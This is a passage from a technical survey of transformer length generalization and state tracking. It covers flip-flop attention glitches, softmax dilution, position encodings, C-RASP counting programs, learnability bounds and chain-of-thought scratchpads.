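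However, the same theorem rules out returning the first bit, a task transformers learn reliably at practical lengths. For a network with eight layers and 512 numbers per position, the theorem guarantees at least N^26.9 insensitive strings of length N when N is large enough. That is more than the total number of strings, 2^N, until N passes 200, so the guarantee cannot apply to the 40-bit strings in Liu and colleagues' tests.

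The theorem also assumes that normalization can amplify without limit. Real networks add a small constant ε to the variance before dividing, which caps the amplification at (1 + 1/√ε)^L for L layers. Kövér and colleagues prove that with any such cap, a transformer can compute only constant functions with a fixed margin of confidence on sufficiently long inputs. But with eight layers and the common setting ε = 10^-5, the cap is about 10^20, so the result may apply only to inputs far longer than any used in practice.

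Their experiments give more direct evidence about inputs of ordinary length. With each of four random initialization methods, flipping a single bit had little effect on a transformer's output for most inputs. After training, transformers that learned majority or the first bit had about the right sensitivity on each input, while those trained on parity did not.

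## Why do transformers lose a single remembered bit?

A network that computes parity by counting has to handle counts that may not have appeared in training. The flip-flop is a much simpler task, because one attention head can find the latest write and copy its value. Even so, transformers that seem to have learned the flip-flop perfectly sometimes return the wrong bit. Liu and colleagues reported these errors in 2023 and named them attention glitches. Researchers who design new kinds of attention have since used the flip-flop as a test.

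### Three instructions and one bit

The test turns the flip-flop into a small language. Each string alternates between instructions and bits. The instruction w (write) stores the bit after it, i (ignore) has no effect, and r (read) must come before a copy of the stored bit. For example, the string

w 0 i 1 w 1 i 0 r 1

stores 0, ignores 1, stores 1, ignores 0 and reads 1. If it ended in "r 0", it would be invalid. Every string starts with w and ends with r. The bits after w and i are random, so in the main experiments the network only has to predict the bits after r.

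Liu and colleagues trained the networks on strings of 256 instructions (512 symbols). About 80% of the instructions were ignores, 10% were writes and 10% were reads. They then tested the networks on strings of the same length with two other mixtures of instructions. In the sparse test, 98% of the instructions were ignores, which put long gaps between writes and reads. In the dense test, only 10% were ignores, and the rest were split evenly between writes and reads.

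Training can produce any valid string, but some kinds are extremely rare. A standard training run contained 160,000 strings with about four million reads. On average, only about 70 of those reads would come more than 100 instructions after the latest write, compared with about a quarter of reads in the sparse test. Strings in the dense test contain about 115 writes on average, compared with 26 in training.

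Liu and colleagues count any error as a failure. This is strict, but a larger algorithm may use a flip-flop many times. If each lookup is right 99.9% of the time and errors are independent, the chance of getting all 1,000 lookups right is 37%.

### Errors that come and go

The baseline transformer had six layers, eight heads per layer and 19 million parameters. Liu and colleagues trained it with 500 different random seeds, and they trained 10,625 transformers in total. On 26,508 reads from new strings like those in training, the final networks made no errors, except in a few runs that had not converged.

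Most networks made errors on the sparse and dense strings. The error rate varied widely between runs that differed only in their starting weights or the order of the data. It also fluctuated sharply within a single run while the error on ordinary strings stayed flat. Some runs passed the harder tests, but their scores on ordinary strings did not distinguish them from the others. The mistakes occurred at many distances from the latest write.

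A one-layer LSTM with 133,000 parameters made no errors on either test in any of 100 runs, after training on one-twentieth as many samples. To ignore an instruction, an LSTM only has to leave its hidden state unchanged, which works the same way after one ignore instruction or 200. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that recurrent networks may still fail at much greater distances.

Relying too much on recent symbols may contribute to the transformers' errors on sparse strings, where a write comes about once in every 100 instructions. It cannot explain their errors on dense strings, where the latest write is usually only one or two instructions back. Even on sparse strings, the transformers got most reads right, while a network that used only the last ten instructions would mostly be guessing.

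### When attention spreads too thin

Softmax gives every position some weight, so attention to the right write weakens as the number of other positions grows. Suppose that the right position scores g higher than each of the other T − 1 positions. Its weight is then

e^g / (e^g + T − 1).

With g = 6, this weight is about 0.44 at T = 512 and 0.07 at T = 5,000. Keeping it at 0.99 would take a gap of 10.8 at T = 512 and 13.1 at T = 5,000. The gap has to grow with the logarithm of T, but the model's fixed parameters limit it. Liu and colleagues prove that if all scores lie between −σ and σ, no position can get more weight than this formula gives with g = 2σ. *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024) proves a more general result, that when scores stay bounded, the weight of every item shrinks in proportion to 1/n as the number of items n grows.

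The dilution of attention over longer strings cannot alone explain the original results, because the test strings were exactly as long as the training strings. Weak attention to the remembered bit is also harmless if the network makes the ignored bits contribute nothing to the head's output. That output is then small but still points towards the right answer, and layer normalization can enlarge it.

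Older writes are harder to cancel out, because they carry the same kind of information as the latest one. If the latest write scores 3 higher than every older write, it counts as much as e^3, or about 20, of them. The read then fails when older writes with the opposite bit outnumber those with the same bit by more than 20. Near the end of an average training string there are about 25 older writes, each equally likely to hold 0 or 1, and this happens about once in 100,000 reads, so the network would look perfect on ordinary strings. Near the end of an average dense string there are about 114 older writes, and it happens about once in 40 reads.

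Dilution alone does not explain transformers' failures on this task, although *The UNDO Flip-Flop* (2026) attributes them to it. In *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention*, Vasylenko, Pitorro and colleagues (2025) tested entmax, a replacement for softmax that gives low-scoring positions a weight of exactly zero. They trained on flip-flop strings of up to 64 symbols and compared ways of encoding position. One was rotary position encoding (RoPE), which is common in current language models and rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on position. With RoPE, entmax had an accuracy of 89% at 256 symbols, compared with 97% for softmax, and was no better than guessing at 1,024 symbols.

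Ordinary softmax did far better with a different position encoding, ALiBi, which lowers each score in proportion to its distance from the current position and so favors newer writes over older ones. With ALiBi, softmax stayed at least 99.7% accurate at every length up to about 32,000 symbols. The weight of a distant write still becomes tiny, so the network presumably learns to cancel the ignored bits. These results are from the best of several training runs, and 99.7% would still count as a failure under the original criterion. But they suggest that how a network combines content and position matters at least as much as how sharply it attends.

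### Confident attention to the wrong position

A head that attends to only one position avoids dilution but can attend to the wrong one. Liu and colleagues analyse a one-layer, one-head network that encodes position j as a number proportional to j. The attention score from position t to position j then includes a term u·t·j, where u depends on the learned weights. They prove that the network can work at every length only if u is exactly zero.

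If u is positive, the head favours recent positions in a long enough string, whatever they contain. Suppose that u is 0.00002, that a write gets a fixed bonus of 6, and that scores otherwise depend only on position. Suppose also that the string has one write at the start, followed only by ignores. Before the bonus, the head at the last position scores that position u·T·(T − 1) higher than the first. At T = 500 this difference is 5.0, less than the bonus, so the head attends to the write. At T = 600 it is 7.2, so the head attends to an ignore instead.

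If u is negative, the head gives more weight to early positions when the string is long enough. If such a string has one write at the start and another just before the end, the head will select the first. Training is unlikely to make u exactly zero, and a small error doesn't show up in strings of ordinary length.

Liu and colleagues observed this kind of drift in a network with one layer and one head. They used a simpler version of the task, in which each write and its value form a single symbol. They trained the network on sequences of 500 symbols, about half of them writes, then gave it a sequence of 834 symbols whose last 800 were ignores. Attention went to the latest write at first, but later positions began to attend to recent ignores, which carry no information about the stored value.

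Some networks instead fixed their attention on a write near the start. Liu and colleagues suggest that early positions get too much emphasis because every later position can attend to them during training. The problem was much more common when half of the training symbols were writes than when a tenth were, but the researchers do not have a full explanation for it.

These errors show why sharper attention is not always better. Suppose an old write scores 6.0 and the latest one 5.9. Softmax divides the weight between them almost evenly, 52% to 48%. If the network multiplies all its scores by 100, the old write gets more than 99.99%. Sharpening puts more weight on the highest-scoring write but doesn't correct the order of the scores. The ordinary training loss penalizes choosing the wrong write, but only on strings in the training data.

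### Rare data, scale and regularization

The most effective repair was adding the rare strings to the training data. Liu and colleagues trained 25 baseline networks on an equal mixture of ordinary, sparse and dense strings. All of them made far fewer errors, and six made none on the tests. Those tests contained about 700,000 reads, so a network with an error rate of one in a million would have about a 50% chance of a perfect score. Because the training data now includes sparse and dense strings, the tests no longer measure out-of-distribution generalization. The repair also works only if the developer knows in advance which rare cases will matter.

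The other remedies leave the training distribution as it was:

| Remedy | Effect on errors |
|---|---|
| Three or ten times more training | Fewer on sparse strings, but more on dense ones |
| Larger or smaller networks | No consistent trend |
| Dropout of half the embedding values | About 100 times fewer on sparse strings |
| Losses that reward sharp attention | About ten times fewer on sparse strings |
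| Position encodings that training cannot change | Fewer on dense strings, no clear benefit on sparse ones |

The attention-sharpening losses penalize a head during training for spreading its attention over many positions. One version penalizes the entropy of the attention weights, and others reward a large maximum weight or a large sum of squared weights. These losses made many attention patterns easier to read. In one six-layer network, a head in the first layer attended exactly to the latest write, as in the hand-built solution. Without the losses, networks often used several heads in complicated ways, and some gave the most attention to an incorrect position yet still answered correctly.

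Liu and colleagues got the best results by searching over dropout, position encodings and attention-sharpening losses together, and gradually changing the strength of those losses during training. Even the best settings did not reliably produce an error-free network. Changing the softmax temperature, which scales all the scores, did not remove the errors either and mostly made them worse. It was also hard to find a setting that improved results on both tests.

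### Measuring distance by what matters

Later work explains why a remedy for one test can fail on the other. Opper, Fernandez and colleagues (2025) argue in *TRA* that a flip-flop head has to use content first and position second, finding the writes and then choosing the most recent one. Ordinary attention adds the two together. If position counts for too much, a recent ignore can get more attention than a distant write, and if it counts for too little, an old write can get more attention than the latest one.

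Their remedy, threshold relative attention (TRA), first removes every position whose content score is not positive, then measures distance by counting only the positions that remain. If only writes remain, the latest write is always the nearest, however many ignores come after it. *Contextual Position Encoding* (2024) describes a related method, CoPE, where the network learns which tokens to count. CoPE can count only the writes, so that the latest write is always at position 1, but it does not remove the other tokens from the softmax.

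Opper and colleagues trained four-layer transformers with nine schemes, and all nine scored 100% on ordinary strings. The table shows the results for six of them on the harder tests, as the percentage of strings with no errors, averaged over four runs.

| Scheme | Sparse | Dense |
|---|---|---|
| No position encoding | 99.97 | 0.15 |
| Learned absolute positions | 90.6 | 27.4 |
| Rotary (RoPE) | 72.8 | 100 |
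| Forgetting Transformer | 93.4 | 100 |
| CoPE | 95.1 | 100 |
| TRA | 100 | 100 |

Without position encodings, the network ignored distractions well but could not reliably tell which of many writes was the latest. With RoPE, it had the opposite problem. The scores overstate the dense failures because a dense string contains about 115 reads. If errors were independent, a network that got 94.5% of those reads right would score only 0.15%. TRA's perfect scores are impressive, but they come from only four runs, compared with 500 baseline networks in the original study.

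The Forgetting Transformer learns a gate for each token that can reduce attention to everything before it, so a new write can suppress all the old ones. *First Passage Attention* (Liu, 2026, a different Liu) tested this and other mechanisms in one-layer networks, using strings with 80% ignores and allowing up to 1% errors. The Forgetting Transformer and an LSTM succeeded in all 15 runs, and softmax with RoPE failed in all 15. This comparison may be unfair to ordinary attention, because the hand-built solution for this version of the task uses two layers, the first of which finds the bits that come directly after a w.

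*PaTH Attention* (2025) lets the tokens between two positions change the attention score in a more general way, through a product of matrices. With two heads, one such layer can solve a problem as hard as any in NC1, which is probably beyond ordinary transformers of fixed depth. The flip-flop doesn't require this extra power, although it can't be expressed in the counting language C-RASP. In all these mechanisms, the effect of distance depends on the tokens in between. This moves attention closer to recurrence, where each symbol determines what stays in memory.

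### Do glitches cause hallucinations?

Liu and colleagues also hypothesized that attention glitches cause some of the closed-domain hallucinations of language models, in which a model contradicts information in its own context, as opposed to making false claims about the outside world. They suggested that language models contain internal parts that work like flip-flops, for example to store the carry during an addition. A glitch in one of these parts could spoil an otherwise correct chain of reasoning.

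Liu and colleagues did not test this hypothesis. They showed that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 sometimes made mistakes when adding long numbers, but they chose the examples by hand. They also translated the flip-flop into English, with "Alice turns the light on" as a write and "Bob eats a banana" as an ignore. Models from GPT-2 to GPT-NeoX-20B (20 billion parameters) then had to complete a sentence about the state of the light. Larger models did better, but all of them got worse as the sequences grew longer. This resembles the behaviour of the small transformers but doesn't show that attention caused the mistakes. Liu and colleagues note that researchers cannot control the training data of such models and may not agree on which internal parts count as flip-flops.

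Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence in *When Context Changes*. They repeatedly gave a variable new values and asked language models for the current one. This task is a flip-flop with more than two values. In one experiment, the open model Qwen2.5-7B made 333 errors, 331 of which were old values of the right variable. It was almost perfect on equally long prompts without repeated updates, so length alone did not cause the errors.

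The models still held the current value. When Qwen returned an old value, a linear probe of its final layer still gave the current one an average probability of 84.8%. *Lost with a Map* (2026) similarly found that old and new values both remained readable after an update in eight language models. Guo and colleagues measured how Qwen divided its attention between old and current values, and found that the share going to old values was 19.4 percentage points higher on the failures than on correct answers.

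They also intervened in the models to test whether attention caused the errors. In the small model Pythia-160M, removing heads that favoured old values corrected 38.4% of the old-value errors in new examples, while removing randomly chosen heads from the same layers corrected 8.7%. In larger models from four families, redirecting attention towards the current value corrected most such errors without retraining. In their simplified mathematical model, as in the calculation for dense strings, errors occur because several old values together outweigh the current one, even if none does so alone.

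This supports a narrow version of the hypothesis, that language models sometimes contradict their context because attention selects an outdated value. But the prompts were designed to provoke this error, with many competing values and a direct question about the latest one. *Unable to Forget* (2025) used a similar design, with up to 46 variables and 400 different values. Neither study measures how many hallucinations in ordinary use have this cause, and attention to old values under heavy interference may be a different fault from a rare error on an easy string.

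The difficulty also depends on the model. When a variable had 256 old values, GPT-4o returned one of them on 32 of 36 prompts, even though it could reason briefly before answering. Guo and colleagues found that GPT-5 and Gemini answered all 36 correctly.

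## On which automata do transformers generalize to longer sequences?

Transformers can get the flip-flop's stored bit wrong even on strings no longer than those in training. Longer strings are also difficult because they contain positions, counts and distances that did not occur in training. Liu and colleagues tested transformers on longer sequences for two tasks, parity and checking nested brackets. An LSTM kept perfect accuracy on both, while the transformers' accuracy dropped sharply at lengths not included in training.

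The result for parity is expected, since an MLP that has memorized the remainder for each count seen in training has none stored for larger counts. The result for brackets is more puzzling, because their nesting depth has a fixed limit, so longer strings add no new states. Later work suggests that generalization to longer sequences depends mostly on whether a network can solve the task by comparing counts, without having to reduce them modulo n or find the most recent write.

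### Unfamiliar positions

A transformer trained on sequences of 40 symbols has never processed the encoding for position 41. To test whether this explained the failures, Liu and colleagues shifted the positions by a random amount during training, so that training covered every position in the tests. Accuracy on longer sequences improved but was not perfect. Removing the position encodings gave similar results, so unfamiliar encodings explain only part of the failures.

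Shifting trains the network on each position but not on larger distances, because two symbols in a 40-symbol string are never more than 39 places apart. *Randomized Positional Encodings Boost Length Generalization of Transformers* (2023) adds larger distances by sampling positions from a range wider than the longest test string and keeping them in order. The first three symbols might get positions 4, 19 and 57, for example. On one task, a network trained this way on strings of up to 40 symbols did well on lengths 41 to 500. It reached that performance much sooner than a network with ordinary encodings trained on strings of up to 500 symbols, because short strings are faster to process (168 training steps per second instead of 22).

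Shimizu, Taniguchi and Matsuo (2026), in *Position Encoding with Random Float Sampling Enhances Length Generalization of Transformers*, sample positions as real numbers instead of whole numbers. Their method also improved results on longer inputs, and it works with several common encodings, including RoPE and ALiBi.

These methods avoid positions that the network didn't see in training, but they don't change what the rest of the network has to compute. On longer sequences, a network that computes parity by counting ones still has to handle counts that didn't occur in training.

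### A programming language for counting

A program in the counting language C-RASP runs at every position of a string. It can test the current symbol, combine true-or-false values with "and" and "not", count the positions so far where a condition holds, and add, subtract and compare these counts. The language has no instruction for finding the latest position where a condition held or for taking remainders.

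*Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* gives a program for brackets nested at most four deep, where a opens a bracket and b closes one. In slightly simplified notation, with #a for the number of a's so far, it reads:

1. lower: #a − #b ≥ 0
2. upper: #a − #b ≤ 4
3. fine: lower and upper
4. always fine: the number of positions so far where "fine" is false equals 0
5. balanced: #a = #b
6. accept: always fine and balanced

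On the string aabb, #a − #b takes the values 1, 2, 1, 0, and the program accepts. On abba the values are 1, 0, −1, 0. The counts balance at the end, but the program rejects the string because line 3 was false at the third symbol. To handle several kinds of bracket, the program needs only more counts, one for each kind at each depth.

A transformer can run such a program with uniform attention, which produces averages like #a/t at position t. To test whether #a − #b is at most 4, the MLP needs only the sign of (#a − #b − 4)/t. It can get 4/t from a start symbol, whose share of uniform attention is proportional to 1/t. This test needs only one threshold at any length, unlike parity, but the values on either side of the threshold get closer together as t grows.

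Position encodings let a program use periodic information, such as whether the current position is even, and local information, such as whether the previous symbol was an a. With periodic information, it can check whether a string of a's has even length. It still can't compute parity, because the number of 1s up to a position depends on the input, not just the position.

### A guarantee in the limit

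Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, prove that an idealized learner succeeds on every task with a C-RASP program, including programs that use periodic and local information. For each length n, the learner works as follows:

- It considers transformers that can process up to n symbols.
- It keeps those that are correct on every input of up to n/2 symbols.
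- From these, it chooses one whose complexity is within 1/n of the lowest possible.

By the theorem, once n is large enough, the chosen transformer is correct on all inputs of up to n symbols, twice the length it was fitted to. Complexity here includes the number of layers and heads, the numerical precision, and the size of the weights. It also includes a penalty for attention scores that depend on position alone, even between distant positions. The penalty discourages the kind of drift that makes a flip-flop head attend to a recent ignore instruction on long strings.

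The proof works by elimination. There are infinitely many transformers, but those of limited complexity implement only finitely many algorithms that apply at every length. Each wrong algorithm makes a mistake at some length, and the learner discards it once n/2 reaches that length. Once n is large enough, only correct algorithms are left.

Unlike this learner, real training uses only a sample of strings, and gradient descent may not find the simplest network that fits them. The theorem gives no value for "large enough". It covers networks with learned absolute position encodings or no position encodings, but not RoPE.

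It is also weaker as a prediction of failure. If no such program can solve a task at every length, the chosen networks may have to become more complex as n grows, but they could still be correct at twice the fitted length. Addition may be an example. Huang and colleagues prove that the limiting transformers in their theory cannot add n-digit numbers. But *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* cites experiments by Nogueira and colleagues in which models trained on 30 digits could add 60-digit numbers. Models trained on 15 digits failed at 20, even with three billion parameters.

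Huang and colleagues tested the theory on 17 regular languages, training transformers on strings of up to 50 symbols. They found C-RASP programs for 13 of the languages and proved that the other four have none. The transformers generalized to lengths of 101 to 150 on the 13 and failed on the four, which included parity and a version of the flip-flop. They chose the network settings by performance at lengths up to 100, which favoured networks that worked on strings somewhat longer than those in training.

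### Which states can counters tell apart?

Finding a program by hand works for 17 languages but doesn't give a general rule. Yang and colleagues found such a rule for C-RASP without position information. Their proof relies on what an integer counter can reveal about a finite automaton's state.

Suppose a program tracks an automaton that can always return to any state it has left. A useful counter in that program must have one fixed value for each state. If the counter grew each time the automaton returned to a state, it would eventually exceed every constant in the program, and comparing it with those constants would always give the same result. Yang and colleagues prove that a program for a finite automaton doesn't need counters that grow in this way.

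This rules out parity. Reading 1 twice returns the automaton to its starting state, so the counter's two changes must add up to zero. Nothing yet distinguishes the two states, so the two changes must also be equal. Both are therefore zero, and the counter can't be used to distinguish odd from even. The same argument rules out S3, S5 and every other group, since repeating any permutation enough times restores the original order. This fits the results of Li and colleagues, whose permutation networks drop sharply in accuracy not far beyond the training length.

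The flip-flop fails for a different reason. "Write 1" leads to state 1 from both states. If no earlier counter distinguishes the two states, a new counter must change by the same amount from each and end at the same value. It must therefore have started at the same value, so it cannot distinguish them either.

Corridors have this problem too. A move right leads to the right-hand end both from the position next to it and from the end itself, where the wall blocks the move. The theory predicts that transformers will not reliably generalize to longer walks, even though corridors were among the easiest automata for them at length 100 and two layers are enough to represent a solution. Brackets of limited depth avoid the problem because exceeding the limit makes the string permanently invalid, whereas a walker who hits a wall stays put and continues.

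### Two similar languages with different results

Yang and colleagues illustrate the difference with two languages. The language (ab+bbaa)* contains every string made by joining copies of ab and bbaa in any order, and (ab+aabb)* is built the same way from ab and aabb. Their automata look almost identical, but only (ab+bbaa)* has a C-RASP program.

Call #a − #b the height. Within the block bbaa, the height goes through −1, −2, −1 and 0. It is −1 after b, when the next symbol must be b, and again after bba, when the next symbol must be a. A second counter can separate these cases. It adds 1 for each a that brings the height to −1, and subtracts 1 for each a that brings it to 0. On the string abbbaa, which consists of ab and bbaa, the counters run as follows:

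| Symbol | a | b | b | b | a | a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Height | 1 | 0 | −1 | −2 | −1 | 0 |
| Second counter | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The two counters together identify every state. A third can count forbidden moves, and the program accepts if there were none and the final height is 0.

In the block aabb, the height goes through 1, 2, 1 and 0. It is 1 both after a, when another a is allowed, and after aab, when another a is not. In both cases a single b completes the block and returns the automaton to its start. As with the flip-flop, each counter must therefore have the same value after a as after aab. Without a way to distinguish the two cases, a program cannot reject aababb, which has a second inner pair before the outer pair closes.

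The task is easier when each outer pair can contain any number of inner pairs. The resulting language, (a(ab)*b)*, consists of brackets nested at most two deep and has a C-RASP program. A limit of one inner pair makes the task harder because the network would have to restart its count every time an outer pair closes.

### Integers in place of flip-flops and groups

The regular languages in C-RASP are exactly those that cascades of bounded-depth bracket checkers can recognize. This general theorem resembles Krohn–Rhodes theory, with bracket checkers in place of flip-flops and simple groups. The bracket checkers are built from integer counters. For (ab)*, Yang and colleagues use three counters in sequence. The first tracks the height, the second registers any forbidden move, and the third distinguishes the empty string from ab, which has the same height.

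Yang and colleagues' algorithm tests an automaton by repeatedly adding to the cascade a counter that separates states the earlier counters could not. If some states are still merged and no new counter can separate them, the language is outside C-RASP. The algorithm runs in time polynomial in the size of the automaton's monoid, so it is efficient when the monoid is small, but an automaton with n states can have a monoid of up to n^n maps.

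A simpler test can sometimes give a quick answer. For a map m, let m^ω be the power of m that no longer changes when composed with itself. Every regular language in C-RASP satisfies

(x y^ω)^ω x = (x y^ω)^ω

for all maps x and y in its monoid, with maps applied from left to right. For the flip-flop, let x be "write 1" and y be "write 2". The left side then ends by writing 1 and the right side by writing 2, so the flip-flop fails. In a group, every m^ω is the identity, so the equation reduces to x = identity and fails for every other x. Some languages outside C-RASP pass this test, so only the full algorithm can confirm that a language belongs to it.

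### The test on 125 languages

Yang and colleagues trained transformers on 125 regular languages to give the automaton's state after every symbol. They used 8,000 training strings of up to 50 symbols for each language, then tested the networks on strings of up to 500 symbols. Accuracy stayed nearly perfect well beyond the training lengths on languages in C-RASP, but fell rapidly on the others, usually soon after length 50.

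The experiment was designed to match the theory. The networks had no position encodings, and a separator followed each symbol. The networks answered only at the separators, so they could not read the latest symbol directly from the current position. Otherwise, a network could solve some tasks outside C-RASP, such as checking whether the last symbol was a b, without using attention.

Yang and colleagues selected networks in a way that favored high accuracy on longer strings. For each language, they tried 54 combinations of depth, number of heads, width and learning rate, and more if none reached 100% accuracy on strings of the training lengths. Among the combinations that reached 100%, they chose the one with the highest accuracy on the longest test strings. They then retrained it from up to 1,000 different starting weights until five runs reached 100% at the training lengths. The main plots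 show the best of these five runs.

The plots therefore show what training can achieve in favourable cases, but not how often an ordinary run succeeds or whether a developer without long test strings could identify a good network. The same procedure strengthens the result for languages outside C-RASP, because even the best networks failed on them.

Averaging over the five successful runs gave the same division between languages, as did using ten times as much data for 100 of them. Yang and colleagues also tested 50 languages with deeper nesting, training on strings of up to 200 symbols and testing on strings of up to 500, and found similar results.

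The selection may help explain why Liu and colleagues got such different results on brackets. Brackets of limited depth are in C-RASP, yet the transformers in their study failed on longer strings even without position encodings. Liu and colleagues did not search as extensively for settings that worked on the longest strings, but the two studies also differ in other ways.

Results also conflict for languages that are in C-RASP but not r-trivial, meaning their automata can return to states they have left. Li and Cotterell reported that transformers consistently fail to generalize on these languages. Yang and colleagues point out that Li and Cotterell tested only three of them. Li and Cotterell also had the transformers give one accept-or-reject answer per string instead of a state at every step. The type of label made a large difference when transformers learned parity at a single length, so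 it may matter here too.

### How long do training strings need to be?

Huang and colleagues' guarantee does not specify how long the training strings must be. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* proves that, in general, no algorithm can compute a sufficient length from a program's size, even for programs that correspond to two-layer transformers.

The proof translates each polynomial equation in whole numbers into a C-RASP program that accepts some string if and only if the equation has a solution. For x + y = z, the program accepts strings in which the number of x's plus the number of y's equals the number of z's. For multiplication, the strings contain repeated blocks, and the program checks by counting that the blocks have equal length. If we could calculate a sufficient training length, we could determine whether an equation has a solution by trying every string up to that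 length. But Matiyasevich proved, in answer to Hilbert's tenth problem, that no algorithm can decide this for every equation.

The difficulty arises even if the correct automaton rejects every string, because the learner must rule out programs whose first accepted string may be extremely long. Finite automata alone would be much easier to identify, because any two automata with n states that recognize different languages disagree on some string shorter than 2n. Transformers have this problem because they can represent programs that count without limit.

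Restricting the numerical precision makes the bounds computable, but they are still large. If the attention sums also have a fixed number of bits, the sufficient length is exponential in the size of the network, and in the worst case no shorter length is enough. For example, a program that checks for at least 2^20 a's only needs to store a 21-bit number, but it rejects every string shorter than about a million symbols.

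Long repetitive strings like these have short descriptions. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) measures strings by their compressed length instead, so a million a's in a row count as a short string. The sufficient length is then only polynomial. But the number of training strings needed is still exponential in program size in the worst case, both for C-RASP programs of depth one and for the fragment that matches fixed precision, the two program classes in the paper.

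*Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* studies how the number and length of training strings trade off in fixed-precision transformers without position encodings. The proof builds an automaton that detects any disagreement between the correct transformer and the learned one. This automaton can never return to a state it has left, so the number of times it can change state has a limit, C. If the two transformers agree on every string of up to C symbols, they agree on all strings.

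With random training strings, most should be longer than C. Let s be the number of symbols in the alphabet. At each step, a random symbol moves the automaton forward with probability at least 1/s until it reaches a final state. Let P(K) be the probability of at least C successes in K trials that each succeed with probability 1/s. After training on N random strings of up to K symbols, the error rate at length limit K or any larger limit is, with high probability, at most

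(s / (s − 1)) · B / (N · P(K)),

where B depends on the sizes of the two transformers.

Suppose the alphabet has two symbols and C is 20. P(K) is about one in a million for K = 20, one in 20 for K = 30, and 56% for K = 40. Increasing the length from 20 to 40 therefore reduces the number of strings needed for the same bound by a factor of about 590,000. Longer strings can reduce that number by less than another factor of two.

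Experiments with ordinary gradient training showed a similar trade-off. In one task, the network had to detect whether all 15 letters of an alphabet had appeared. For a fixed total number of training symbols, training on fewer but longer strings often gave better accuracy on strings five times the training length. The constants in the bounds are too large to give realistic numbers for a particular network. The bounds apply only to r-trivial tasks, which exclude parity, the flip-flop and (ab)*.

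### Does learning one length help with another?

A network that had learned the automaton's transition rule could use short strings to learn about long ones. Ebrahimi and colleagues measured this with a sharing factor,

κ = (N_2 + N_3 + … + N_L) / N_joint.

N_n is the size of the smallest training set from which a separate network learns to handle length n, and N_joint is the size of the smallest set from which one network learns to handle all lengths from 2 to L. If κ is well above 1, examples of one length help the network learn others. If κ is about 1, the network gains nothing from learning the lengths together, and if it is below 1, learning some lengths interferes with learning others.

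For addition modulo 5 with L up to 10, the transformer's κ was around 1 or lower in every format. κ fell to 0.28 when the transformer wrote out the running totals after the input, so learning all lengths together took about 3.6 times as much data as learning them separately. An LSTM and another recurrent network had κ far above 1 when trained with either the final answer or the running total at each symbol as labels.

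When each symbol was labeled with the running total, the transformer needed only about 9,200 examples for sequences of exactly 20 numbers, compared with the two million for all lengths up to 20. The LSTM needed 80 examples for all lengths up to 20. It needed only 47 for lengths up to 30, because longer sequences contain more labels and every label helps it learn the same rule.

The networks with a high sharing factor κ also generalized beyond their training lengths, while those with κ at or below 1 did not. This suggests that how much data a network needs in-distribution can help predict whether it will fail on longer sequences. But Ebrahimi and colleagues tested only modular addition and S5, which are both groups and so outside C-RASP. Transformers might share much more between lengths on bracket matching, where counting works at every length.

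Larger transformers do not seem to remove the difference. In state-tracking experiments, *What Makes Recurrence Generalize Across Lengths?* (2026) found that making fixed-depth transformers larger increased the sequence length they could handle far less than adding recurrence did. Even the recurrent models fell to near chance on much longer sequences.

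## Does writing out the intermediate states restore robustness?

An LSTM stays accurate on unusual strings because it applies the same small rule at every symbol. A transformer can work this way if it writes each state as a token and reads it before computing the next state. Researchers call these written states a chain of thought, or a scratchpad in older papers. In experiments on parity and nested brackets, writing out the states fixed the failures of learned shortcuts, but only when the network's attention was also biased toward recent tokens.

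### One small step per token

To output q_500 in a single pass, a transformer must combine 500 symbols in a fixed number of layers. If q_499 is already in the text, the transformer needs only that state and symbol 500. One layer is enough, because attention brings the two tokens together and the MLP looks up δ(q_499, σ_500). The lookup table stays the same size however long the input is, with four entries for parity and 14,400 for S5 if every permutation can be a symbol.

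Each written token passes through all L layers and then becomes input for the next pass, so a chain of T states allows up to T·L layers of sequential computation instead of L. The argument that fixed-depth transformers probably can't track S5 covers only a constant number of passes, so it doesn't apply to a chain that grows with the input. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) proves that transformers with slightly modified normalization can recognize every regular language if they write a number of steps proportional to the input length, but a logarithmic number of steps adds little.

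Written states also make the task easier to learn. Hahn and Rofin's parity networks were far less fragile when they wrote out the running parity. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) derives a much better learning guarantee for parity with written steps than without them. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2025) proves that gradient descent can train a one-layer transformer to track states by writing them out, even for permutations of five objects.

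### Why attention has to favour recent tokens

Liu and colleagues trained transformers on sequences that alternate between symbols and states:

σ_1, q_1, σ_2, q_2, …, q_{T−1}, σ_T.

The network predicts the state after each symbol, and only these predictions count toward the loss. The sequence contains the correct states during training and the network's own predictions at test time. On the string 10110, for example, it reads 1 and writes 1, reads 0 and writes 1, reads 1 and writes 0, and so on.

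They combined this format with a recency bias, which lowers attention scores as distance increases, as ALiBi does. They trained the transformers on strings of 40 symbols, then ran the tests that ordinary transformers had failed: parity strings with unusual shares of 1s, and parity and bracket strings of 8 to 128 symbols. With both changes, the transformers kept perfect accuracy on all of these tests, as the LSTM did.

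Without the recency bias, writing out the states did not improve accuracy on longer strings. All the input symbols are still in the context, so the network can count the 1s as before without using the states. Counting and the step-by-step rule give the same answers on ordinary training strings, so the loss does little to favor the rule.

A recency bias makes counting difficult. Suppose each step back lowers the attention score by 1 and all tokens otherwise score the same. The current symbol and the state just before it then get 86% of the weight in a long sequence, while all the tokens more than ten places back share less than 0.01%. A head can no longer average over the whole string, so the MLP receives no reliable count. The weight on the two useful tokens also stays almost constant as the string grows.

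Liu and colleagues do not expect the recency bias to help without written states, because a string's parity depends equally on every bit. The method needs both parts because the states summarize the past and the bias discourages the network from recomputing that summary another way.

### How short can the chain be?

For some automata, there is a limit to how far the chain of thought can be shortened to save time. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (Amiri, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proves that when each attention head attends to exactly one position, the length of any chain of thought for parity must grow at least in proportion to the input length.

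The proof fixes some input bits to well-chosen values, so that each vector in the network depends on at most c of the remaining bits, where c does not grow with the input length. Fixing a limited number of further bits for each written token then determines the whole chain and the answer. If the chain is much shorter than the input, many bits are still free once the answer is determined. This is impossible for parity, because flipping any free bit would change the answer.

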